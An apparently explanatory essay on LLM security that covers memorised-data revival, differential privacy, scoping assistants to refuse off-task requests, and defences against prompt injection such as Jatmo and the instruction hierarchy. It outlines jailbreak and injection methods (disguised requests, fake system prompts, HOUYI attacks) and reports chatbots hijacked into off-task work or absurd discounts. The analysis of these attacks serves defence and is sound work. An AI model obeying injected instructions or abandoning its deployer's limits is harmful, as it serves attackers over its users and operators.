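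Company addresses follow patterns, so a model that learns to put an initial before a surname will get some right without having memorised any. To separate guessing from memory, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, compared two versions of GPT-2 Medium, only one of which had seen 100 target addresses. Later training on unrelated text had reduced that version's recall to 42 of the 100. The team then fine-tuned it on 50 name-and-address pairs it had generated itself, and recall rose to 63. When they made the same change to the weights of the other version, it still got 13 right, as it had before. A model can therefore guess about 13 of the addresses, and the contrast between the versions is strong evidence that the first one's gain came from its earlier exposure to them.

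The effect nearly vanished when Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with random pairings, so it may not extend to API keys. It also failed after deliberate unlearning, where recall stayed at 32% in the stronger of two tests. The fine-tuning data has to resemble the private data, because generic queries without the names produced no gain.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can make old data harder to extract. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), about 30% of previously extractable code samples stopped being extractable after three epochs of fine-tuning, and one model's recall of software licences fell from 69% to 6%. Such losses can be temporary. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that some forgotten email addresses became extractable again when later training data shared sequences of tokens with them. *When Forgetting is not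 Catastrophic* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered while the model trained only on new ones, so a test at the low point would have underestimated what the model could later recall.

The boldest version of the claim comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted novels. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that some of the paper's long matches are genuine, but rejects the 85–90% figure. The figure includes matches as short as five words, pools 100 attempts per excerpt, and comes from prompts that contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. The paper also didn't test text the models had never seen, the control that makes Li and colleagues' result persuasive.

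Revival does occur, then, but in fewer circumstances than originally claimed. A planner fine-tuned on hotel recommendations is unlikely to start outputting strangers' addresses, but a model fine-tuned on contact records might, and an attacker with access to a fine-tuning service can cause this deliberately.

### Removing secrets, deduplication and differential privacy

The best remedy is to remove secrets from the data before training, which works for the same reason as removing them from the prompt. Models seldom need the actual value. A coding assistant, for example, can learn how to call a service from an example with a placeholder. Finding every secret is difficult, though, because some, such as names, lack the recognisable formats that keys have. Szep and colleagues needed pattern matching, a language model and manual checks to label the names in their hospital records.

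Removing repeated copies from the training data (deduplication) takes few resources and reduces the repetition that encourages memorisation. It can't protect a secret that occurs only once, and a model trained for ten epochs still processes each remaining record ten times.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D be a data set and D′ the same data without one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

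P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, including any one record can change the chance of any result only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance δ. To achieve this, training limits the size of each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise.

An attacker who gets one guess at a random nine-digit number succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹ if the number isn't in the training data. With ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, training on one record that contains the number can raise that probability to at most 403 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 96,000. If ten records contain the number, ε has to be multiplied by ten and the bound becomes useless, which is another reason to deduplicate.

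Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with preference training, which rewards a fine-tuned model for masking names. The table gives the number of name matches in the hospital data.

| Llama model size | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Differential privacy (ε = 6) | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9,638 | 11,754 | 5,624 | 6,298 |
| 3 billion | 9,112 | 13,920 | 8,735 | 4,632 |
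| 8 billion | 8,379 | 7,564 | 6,594 | 43 |

These results mostly come from single runs. When the team repeated the smallest model's training, the average reduction from differential privacy was no larger than the variation between runs. The figure of 43 is impressive but ambiguous, because a model that has learned to withhold names also stops guessing them, yet may still store names that another attack could extract.

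How much differential privacy reduced performance depended heavily on the data. On the discharge summaries, the smallest model's score for the follow-up plans fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. On 2,553 pathology reports, accuracy at extracting information fell from 0.86 to 0.55. Small data sets most need the protection, but the added noise also harms performance most on them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when most of the benefit of fine-tuning was lost.

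Their alternative, TRAP, penalises a model during training whenever it assigns a token much more probability than the reference model does. On the mixture with 20 rare secrets, it brought memorisation close to the untrained level with almost no loss of performance. But TRAP offers no formal guarantee and uses half the data to train the reference model, and the team did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

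### Training instructions into the weights

Some developers may want to use the weights to hide the system prompt itself. They can collect answers that a model gives with prompt s and train a new version to give the same answers without it. Formally, they look for weights θ′ that minimise

average over x of KL( p(· | s, x; θ) ‖ p(· | x; θ′) ),

where KL measures how far the second distribution of answers is from the first. Jatmo, a method for building single-task models, likewise produces models that need no task prompt in use.

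An attacker then has no prompt to copy from the context. But if training worked perfectly, the new model would answer exactly as the old one did, so attacks that reconstruct a prompt from ordinary answers would work just as well. Imperfect training would lose some of the rules, probably those that the examples rarely used. The developer would also have to train the model again to change the refund policy.

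### The prompt and the weights compared

| | System prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model can copy the value directly | The model must have memorised the value, and the attacker must find a prompt that recalls it |
| Who can reach it | Users whose conversations include that prompt | Every user of the model, and anyone who obtains the weights |
| Checking what is there | Read the text | Test for particular secrets, with no proof that others are absent |
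| Removal | Edit the prompt before the next conversation | Retrain or attempt unlearning; copies already released stay as they are |

A secret is usually easier to extract from the prompt than from the model's weights, because the prompt contains the full secret every time the model answers. A single record in a large training set may never become extractable. But if a developer moves secrets from the prompt into the training data, any leak is harder to detect and takes much longer to repair.

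Cancelling a leaked password or API key makes every copy useless, including any in the model's weights. Patients' records are more dangerous to train on than keys, even where the model is less likely to repeat them, because a hospital can't cancel a leaked diagnosis.

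## Whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model refuse other tasks

Fine-tuning the travel planner on customer conversations can make it memorize some of them. Developers may accept that risk because they expect the fine-tuned model to plan travel and refuse unrelated requests, such as chemistry homework. That outcome depends largely on whether the training data includes refusals and how varied they are.

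### Assistants that leave their job

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer, found that its sales chatbot would agree to almost any request. Boing Boing (2023) collected examples, including a deal on a Tesla and fan fiction about a racing driver. In the best-known exchange, the bot agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Fortune (2024) reported that a month later the delivery company DPD switched off its chatbot after it swore at a customer and insulted the company, and that DPD blamed a system update.

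Newer bots have the same problem. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, from April 2026, describes users getting Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, and claimed that only a simple keyword filter kept it on topic. In March, Tom's Hardware described a customer who had asked Rufus a complex technical modelling question. The Information reports that Sierra, which supplies chatbots to other companies, apologised to Gap after someone got the retailer's assistant to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany.

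Some of the stories are probably false. A source told Fast Company that McDonald's had investigated viral claims about its bot debugging code and found no evidence for them. Chipotle denied that its bot, Pepper, could write code, and called one viral post "Photoshopped". But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from June 2026, reports that one developer built a working interface to Pepper, another connected it to a coding program, and Chipotle then changed the product to stop this. Gizmodo quotes nobody from Chipotle, so the conflict is unresolved, but Chipotle would have had little reason to make that change if Pepper couldn't write code.

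Off-task answers cost money. In a CIO.com article quoted on SoylentNews, Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI estimates that an ordinary support question takes 200 to 300 tokens and a simple coding request more than 2,000. The same article, copied on longform.social, quotes a sceptic who asks why anyone would use a company's chatbot for coding when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that many corporate chatbots don't have the usage limits that free ones do.

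The one-dollar Tahoe is a different failure from the fan fiction, although people usually tell the two stories together. Haggling over cars is a dealer assistant's job, so a model that refused every other task could still agree to a ridiculous price. Tarantas News' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations* (2026), citing CBC News, describes a bot at BMW Toronto that told a customer that about $28,000 sounded reasonable in a buy-back deal. A human salesperson then put the price at around $20,000. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a social media post about a British shop whose chatbot issued an 80% discount code after an hour of persuasion. The remedy for these cases is to enforce limits on prices and discounts in code outside the model, as OWASP recommends for the bank's transaction limit.

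### How well a prompt alone keeps an assistant on task

The easiest way to limit a model to one job is to describe the job in the system prompt and tell the model to decline everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. The prompts were more careful than many real ones, and each set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't do, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock refusal and some examples.

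Each assistant then received three kinds of request in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 legitimate questions, which a model wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects
- the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to look like the assistant's normal business

The rewriting was supposed to change a question's appearance but not its content. According to an automated check, the content stayed the same in 98.6% of cases.

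The benchmark's score combines the percentage of legitimate requests that a model accepts, A, with the percentage of out-of-scope requests that it refuses, R, where R is the average of the rates for plain and disguised requests:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which is low if either number is low. In English, Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of legitimate requests, which is A. It refused 69.73% of the plain out-of-scope requests but only 4.21% of the disguised ones, and R is the average of these, 36.97. The score is therefore 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / 136.59, or 53.9, whereas an ordinary average of A and R would be 68.3. A model that answers everything scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 50.

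| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
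| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both plain and disguised off-task requests and rarely refused legitimate ones, so a prompt can be enough to keep a strong model on task in this test. Mistral 24B scores well among the open models, but partly because it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate requests. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku caught far more disguised requests than plain ones. Perhaps the disguised questions looked like the manipulation its prompt warned about, while plain exam questions looked harmless.

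Lei and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at refusing. Among the Qwen-3 models, the reasoning versions refused fewer plain out-of-scope requests in English (50% on average, against 74% for the non-reasoning versions) but slightly more disguised ones (23% against 18%). One reasoning model with 30 billion parameters refused 93% of disguised requests, while a related model with 32 billion refused 4%.

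Answering one out-of-scope request can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues first gave the human resources helper a disguised out-of-scope request that the model was known to accept, then tried another out-of-scope request. On Llama-3.3 70B, refusals of plain requests fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, and refusals of disguised ones from 68.9% to 2.8%. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain requests, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. This is probably because the earlier answer stays in the context and serves as an example of what the assistant does.

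Few customers ask a bank's chatbot multiple-choice exam questions, so these OffTopicEval scores may not carry over to requests for code or recipes. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's job with another disguise, which they did not publish. Every model in the table now has a successor, but no OffTopicEval scores seem to be available for the newer models. The newest models resisted the Nevan audit much better than their predecessors, which suggests that they follow system prompts more firmly, but that audit tested only one rule, about a secret code.

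### Training a model to accept some tasks and refuse others

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, ran the most direct test of whether training does better than a prompt. They gave each method an accept set A, with examples of the assigned tasks, and a reject set R, with examples of other tasks. Write g(x) = 1 if the model refuses request x, and g(x) = 0 if it answers. Scoping then means changing the model so that

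the average of g(x) over A is close to 0, and the average of g(x) over R is close to 1,

without making the model worse at the tasks in A.

The tasks came mostly from a public collection of instructions with reference answers. They included judging the sentiment of reviews, summarising news, writing story endings and working out what a described function returns. Each set had 2,048 requests by default. The team also tested requests from categories that appeared in neither set, because developers can't list everything users might ask for, and so most off-task requests in real use are of this unfamiliar kind.

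They compared six methods, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first used only a system prompt, which listed the accepted tasks and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that." to anything else. The other five also used this prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the reference answer to each request in A and the stock refusal to each request in R. Direct preference optimisation used pairs containing the reference answer and the refusal, with the reference answer preferred for requests in A and the refusal preferred for requests in R. This training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

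The fourth method adds a probe without changing the language model. The probe averages the model's internal activations over the request at each layer and feeds the averages to a small neural network, which classifies the request as one to accept or reject. If the request is rejected, the application can return a refusal without having the model generate an answer.

Circuit breakers, a technique from work on harmful requests, changes the activations. Let r(x) be the original model's activations at chosen layers and r′(x) those of the new model. Training minimises a weighted sum of

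‖r′(x) − r(x)‖² for x in A, and max{0, cos(r′(x), r(x))} for x in R.

The first term keeps the model's processing of accepted requests as it was. The second pushes its processing of rejected requests in an unrelated direction, so the model can no longer answer them sensibly. The output is often one repeated token, which Yunis and colleagues counted as a refusal. A real product would have to detect this output and show the customer something better. The sixth method applied supervised fine-tuning, then circuit breakers.

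One experiment tested two assistants built on Mistral-7B. The language assistant had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and continuing a dialogue, and refuse maths problems and program execution. The maths assistant had to do the reverse. The unfamiliar requests were general questions and everyday requests such as recipes. The table shows the percentage of requests that each method refused.

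| Method | Language: legitimate | Language: trained refusals | Language: unfamiliar | Maths: legitimate | Maths: trained refusals | Maths: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
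| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |

Supervised fine-tuning, the method most developers would choose, worked very well on the kinds of request covered in training. It also raised the language assistant's score on its own tasks from 0.25 to 0.46 and almost never made a model refuse a legitimate request. But the fine-tuned language assistant refused only 28% of unfamiliar off-task requests, compared with 42% for the same model with just a prompt. The maths assistant's refusal rate on such requests rose from 28% to 52%.

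The margins around these averages are wide. For the language assistant, the unfamiliar rates were 28 ± 16% and 42 ± 11%. These ranges overlap, so they are not enough to conclude that fine-tuning generally makes a model answer more off-task requests than a prompt does. The gap between 95% and 28% is much too large for these margins to explain.

### Why the refusal examples have to vary

Two rules fit the language assistant's training data equally well. The model could learn to refuse everything that isn't an accepted task, or to refuse maths and program execution and answer everything else. Both rules give the same output on every request in A and R, so the training loss is the same for both. They differ only on the unfamiliar requests. A model that already answers most requests needs less change to learn the second rule.

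More variety in R makes the narrow rule harder to learn. If the refusals cover six kinds of task, a model following the narrow rule has to recognise all six, and the broad rule becomes the simpler fit. The maths assistant, trained on six kinds of refusal example, refused unfamiliar requests more often than the language assistant, trained on two, but the accepted tasks differed too, so variety may not explain the difference. Yunis and colleagues also varied the reject set directly, spreading a fixed 2,048 requests over more and more kinds of task. As variety rose, supervised fine-tuning became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests, even though there were fewer examples of each kind. Circuit breakers worked better than supervised fine-tuning when variety was low.

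The number of training examples mattered much less than their variety, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A developer with a small budget is therefore better off collecting a few refusals each for recipes, code, homework, medical questions and small talk than thousands for one kind of request.

Narrow boundaries follow the same pattern. Yunis and colleagues tried to make a model summarise news and refuse all other summaries. Every trained method managed this when the reject set included other kinds of summary, but supervised fine-tuning had trouble refusing them when it didn't. If the travel planner's developer wants it to refuse requests close to travel, such as visa advice or a dispute with an insurer, it would probably help to include such requests in the reject set.

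Every trained method in the study used examples of refusal, so the experiment doesn't directly test the popular advice to fine-tune on good task examples and expect the model to decline everything else. The results do make that expectation hard to defend. After fine-tuning with two kinds of refusal, the language assistant still answered 72% of unfamiliar requests, and a data set with no refusals gives a model even less basis for refusing. A developer who wants refusals has to train the model to give them.

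A narrowly fine-tuned model can fail at other tasks even if it was never trained to refuse them. A model fine-tuned only on translations may translate a homework question instead of answering it, which is acceptable to the developer. But this is a side effect that depends on how much the training has weakened the model's other behaviours, so the developer can't rely on it for the next request.

### Scoped models under attack

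Yunis and colleagues also tried to make the scoped models answer off-task requests. Their attacks included a false second system prompt, encoded requests, a harmless exchange before the off-task one, and an automated attacker that rewrote its request after each refusal. The attacker could change only the user's text. The plain prompt and supervised fine-tuning both resisted these attacks poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but no method was close to perfect.

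The team's measurements of activations suggest a reason. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly changed how the model processed the last few tokens before its answer, while circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole request. If a refusal depends on the last few tokens, an attacker may be able to avoid it by altering the end of a message. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody varied which tokens' processing was changed while keeping everything else fixed.

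Yunis and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless refusal examples lack variety, even though circuit breakers look like the strongest option in the table. Circuit breakers were difficult to tune because small changes in the number of training steps could change performance greatly, and the right layers to modify differed from model to model. The method also reproduces the system prompt's faults, so the model refused the same 16% of legitimate maths requests with circuit breakers as it did with the prompt.

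### Reminders after the user's message

A developer who can't train the model can repeat the instruction. In OffTopicEval, the user's message comes after the system prompt, and Lei and colleagues suspected that this order weakened the system prompt's influence. They tried adding two different instructions after the user's message. In one version, they told the model to return to its system prompt before answering. In the other, they told it to first restate the user's question in its shortest form, which tends to remove wording that disguises an off-topic request.

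The first version had the larger effect on several open models but did more harm to others. The table gives the English results without and with that version.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% → 1.7% | 69.7% → 98.4% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 98.4% → 99.3% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
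| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 98.9% → 100% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3% → 62.9% | 94.2% → 97.4% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

An added one-sentence reminder did more to make Llama-3.3 70B refuse off-task requests than fine-tuning did for the much smaller Mistral-7B in the study by Yunis and colleagues, though the two tests used different requests. But the reminder also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate requests by 40 percentage points. With it, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more legitimate requests in English, but in Hindi its acceptance fell from 67% to 19%. The restating version usually caused a smaller drop, which for Flash-Lite was 15 points.

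The benchmark's score gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a real assistant gets far more legitimate requests than off-task ones. Suppose the planner receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are off-task. At the rates for Llama-3.3 70B, the reminder would raise the number of customers wrongly refused from about 4 to 16. If the off-task requests were plain, it would cut the number answered from about 15 to 1. Avoiding those 14 answers would mean wrongly refusing 12 more customers, and most shops would consider a lost customer more expensive than a couple of thousand tokens. The reminder would be more worthwhile if all 50 requests were disguised, because the number answered would fall from about 48 to 7.

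More generally, let b be the share of messages that are off-task. A measure that adds Δf to the rate of wrongful refusals and takes Δm off the rate of off-task answers is worth having if

b × Δm × (cost of an off-task answer) > (1 − b) × Δf × (cost of a wrongful refusal).

With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would turn away about 380 more customers over the same 1,000 messages and give at most 28 fewer off-task answers. No plausible weighting of wrongful refusals against off-task answers justifies that. The developer of a children's tutor or a medical scheduler might accept a high rate of wrongful refusals, because an off-task answer could do real harm, but would still want to know b before choosing.

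### Topic classifiers

A separate classifier checks each user message and either passes it to the assistant or blocks it. Unlike an assistant restricted only by a prompt, the classifier outputs only yes or no, so a user can't get it to write code. A well-disguised request may still get past it.

The probe had the best results, refusing more than 90% of unfamiliar requests for both assistants. It also refused 19% of the language assistant's legitimate requests, compared with 1% for supervised fine-tuning. In the example with 1,000 messages, it would turn away about 180 customers. It refused 4% of the maths assistant's legitimate requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on how easily the accepted tasks can be told apart from the rest. The probe did worse on smaller models.

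A probe needs access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API don't have. They can instead use a classifier that reads only the text. Yunis and colleagues call such classifiers brittle but did not test one. Amazon reportedly used a keyword filter, the crudest kind of text classifier, and it evidently failed. A text classifier also has to read the earlier conversation, because a message like "Yes, the second one" is a valid reply to a travel planner but doesn't show its topic on its own.

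Whether a request belongs to the assistant's job is also separate from whether the assistant can answer it. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) uses "out-of-scope" for questions that look relevant to a retrieved document but that the document doesn't answer. A detector trained on those questions would not necessarily catch requests unrelated to the assistant's job, such as help with chemistry homework.

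### Steering a model towards refusal

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Lei and colleagues tried a simple form on three small models with two assistants each, and the scores rose by 3 to 17 points. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version for models that answer questions about images.

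They begin with out-of-scope questions and run each one twice, once alone and once with a refusal such as "Sorry," already attached. Averaging over the questions gives a direction associated with refusing:

s = average activation with the refusal − average activation without it.

For an out-of-scope question with activation h, a small added network learns to change h to h + λs, where λ sets the strength of the change. For in-scope questions, it learns to leave h alone. Another training term keeps the network's changes for the two kinds of question from pointing the same way. On one model, removing this term raised the refusal rate for in-scope questions from at most 9.5% to between 80% and 100%, depending on the subject.

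The team used 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions for training and as many again for testing, with subjects such as biology or art theory as the scope. Averaged over their six scopes and four models, the results by human judgement were:

| Method | Out-of-scope questions refused | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 6% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 54% | 5% |
| Steering | 92% | 2% |

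Fine-tuning results varied widely around the averages. Fine-tuned models refused 100% of out-of-scope questions in one case and 7.5% in another, and one model also refused nearly half of the legitimate art theory questions. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small training set. Yet Yunis and colleagues got good results with a similar number of examples or fewer, so the fine-tuning in this comparison may have been poorly tuned for some of the models.

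The prompt's 6% also reflects the models tested more than prompting itself. These models are small and mostly several years old, and the team notes that such models often haven't been trained to refuse when told to. A current commercial model would start much higher.

The out-of-scope test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions. The 92% is therefore more comparable to Yunis and colleagues' rates for trained refusals, where nearly every method did well, than to their rates for unfamiliar requests, where supervised fine-tuning failed. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of steering would stop a biology assistant from writing a recipe. The developer would also need access to the model's activations and a set of examples for each new scope.

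## Whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model ignore injected instructions

A model should respond differently to an injected instruction than to an off-task request. If the travel planner processes a page with hidden text promoting a hotel, it should treat that text as part of the page and finish the customer's task rather than refuse. Training a model to refuse off-task requests doesn't teach it to do this. The argument for specialisation is that a model which never learned to follow instructions won't follow an attacker's.

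The best evidence for that argument is now three years old. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) built single-task models that ignored nearly every injection the team tried, with almost no loss of quality. The result still matters, but it covers a much smaller class of applications than the advice to specialise implies.

### How Jatmo works

Piet and colleagues attribute prompt injection to instruction tuning and to the use of one channel for both instructions and data. Instruction tuning trains a model on many kinds of request with suitable answers. A base model has not had that training and has only learned to continue text.

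Let P be the developer's instruction and D the data. An ordinary application sends both to an instruction-tuned model M and uses the answer M(P + D). Jatmo uses F(D) instead, where F is a model that does one task and receives no instruction at all. The developer builds F in three steps:

1. Collect a few hundred typical inputs Dᵢ that contain no attacks.
2. Have an instruction-tuned "teacher" model answer each one, so that Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ).
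3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs (Dᵢ, Rᵢ), leaving out P.

An attacker could hijack the teacher model, but it reads only harmless inputs. A developer who has no inputs can have a model generate them. With one real example and 800 synthetic ones, Jatmo models reached 96% of the teacher's quality.

An online shop might show a summary of customers' reviews on each product page, and a competitor could post a review containing an instruction to replace that summary. In the ordinary design, GPT-3.5-Turbo received the shop's instruction and then the reviews, and it followed the most effective injection 93% to 100% of the time, depending on where the injection appeared. The Jatmo model had been trained only on sets of reviews paired with summaries, so it treated the competitor's text as another review. Its summaries were as good as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and the most effective injection succeeded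 at most 2% of the time.

### Results on seven tasks

The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and fine-tuned a base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, on up to 400 examples per task. They attacked each task with 13 injections, ten from HackAPrompt, a public prompt-hacking competition, and three they wrote for the task. Each injection was meant to make the model output one fixed word and nothing else. They tested each one at the start, at a random point in the middle and at the end of the input. The table gives the success rate of the most effective injection at each position.

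| Task | Quality compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo hijacked (start / middle / end) | Jatmo model hijacked (start / middle / end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 2% lower | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Judging sentiment | 2% lower | 100% / 89% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summarising reviews | Same | 98% / 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Translating into French | 1% lower | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
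| Summarising news | Same | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% / 0% / 0% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89% / 84% / 85% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Rating sentence similarity | 1% lower | 99% / not tested / 100% | 0% / not tested / 0% |

Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeed 87% of the time on average. The first version of *Jatmo*, which covered six tasks, reported over 90%, so both numbers circulate. Both versions report that the best attacks on the Jatmo models succeed less than 0.5% of the time.

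The injection that worked on the review summaries was considerably longer than the rest of the input. The scoring also missed a few partial successes, because an answer counted only if it was the fixed word alone. The team read the 3,900 news summaries by hand and found four that included the word along with other text.

A more serious weakness is the choice of target. A competitor wants a summary that calls the product terrible, not one that displays a stray word, and a model that writes summaries can produce that without leaving its task. The recruiter's CV scorer has the same problem. Piet and colleagues describe this threat but didn't measure it. Their test shows that Jatmo models rarely abandon the task, which is weaker evidence that a stranger can't influence how the models do it.

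### What the result doesn't cover

Piet and colleagues acknowledge that each task needs its own model, which rules out interactive chat, and that attackers might find injections the team didn't think of. They expect no protection from fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model, and note that providers increasingly offered only such models.

The travel planner meets almost none of these conditions. It has to follow the customer's instructions while ignoring the hotel's, so a model that follows no instructions would be useless. It does several jobs and needs an instruction to select the next one. It also calls tools, which none of the seven tasks involved.

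*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) seems to be the only later test of Jatmo. Suri and McCrae fine-tuned three small base models and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already followed instructions, on 1,500 sets of beauty-product reviews with summaries written by GPT-3.5. They adapted HOUYI, a framework that generates and recombines injections, and tried 72 injections to make the models add a fixed word to the end of the summary and 72 to make them reveal the current date.

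| Model | Overlap with reference summaries (max. 1) | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, base | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

The last row is the most useful for a developer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same narrow training as the others and still followed every injected instruction. It is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, but the result agrees with what Piet and colleagues predicted.

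The success rates for the base models are far above the original 0.5%, though some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted any date-like text as a revealed date. Suri and McCrae conclude that models which summarise better are easier to hijack, but four models are weak evidence for a trend, and GPT-3.5's overlap score is inflated because that model wrote the reference summaries. They tested only one task. Nobody seems to have attacked a Jatmo model with the much stronger methods that later broke other defences.

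Jatmo also relies on the assumption that a base model fine-tuned on one task doesn't learn to follow instructions in general. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that such models often do. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on one kind of output at a time, such as poems, recipes, maths solutions or Python code, then gave them general requests. A judge compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 won 2.4% of comparisons as a base model and 22.9% after training only on poems. Asked how US states got their names, the poetry model gave an ordinary answer in prose. Models trained on chess games were the exception, answering almost everything with chess moves.

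These results contradict Jatmo's less directly than they seem to, because the inputs differed. Hewitt and colleagues gave each model a request as its whole input, and several of their training sets consisted of requests, such as one for a poem with a given title. An injection in a set of reviews is surrounded by the kind of text the Jatmo model was trained on. In the maths experiment, the model kept to its trained style when the input resembled its training inputs and behaved like a general assistant when it didn't. That could explain why the injection that succeeded against the review model was so long, since most of the input no longer looked like reviews, but nobody has tested this explanation.

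Newer base models may be worse starting points, because a model labelled as a base model may already have learned to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pre-training. Both of their models began following instructions after narrow training, including one whose developers had not deliberately included such data.

In February 2026, the LessWrong post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* described getting Google Translate to answer questions instead of translating them. One question worked about half the time, and several commenters couldn't reproduce the effect. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* links the flaw to Google's switch to Gemini models in late 2025. According to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning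 into a chatbot*, the older "Classic" mode was unaffected. The LessWrong post assumes that Google fine-tuned the model for translation, which nobody outside Google can confirm. If it did, this is the same failure as in the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it resembles the way injected instructions took over apparent translation models in the Nevan audit.

### Training general models to rank instructions

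Most developers need a model that follows some instructions, so most research has tried to teach models whose instructions to follow. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For instructions the model should obey, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For injections, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the injected text.

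The team treated closed tasks, such as summarising or translating, as a special case in which the model should process all of the user's text and follow no instructions within it. This applies Jatmo's principle within a general model. Resistance to prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, even though the team had not trained the model on any. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

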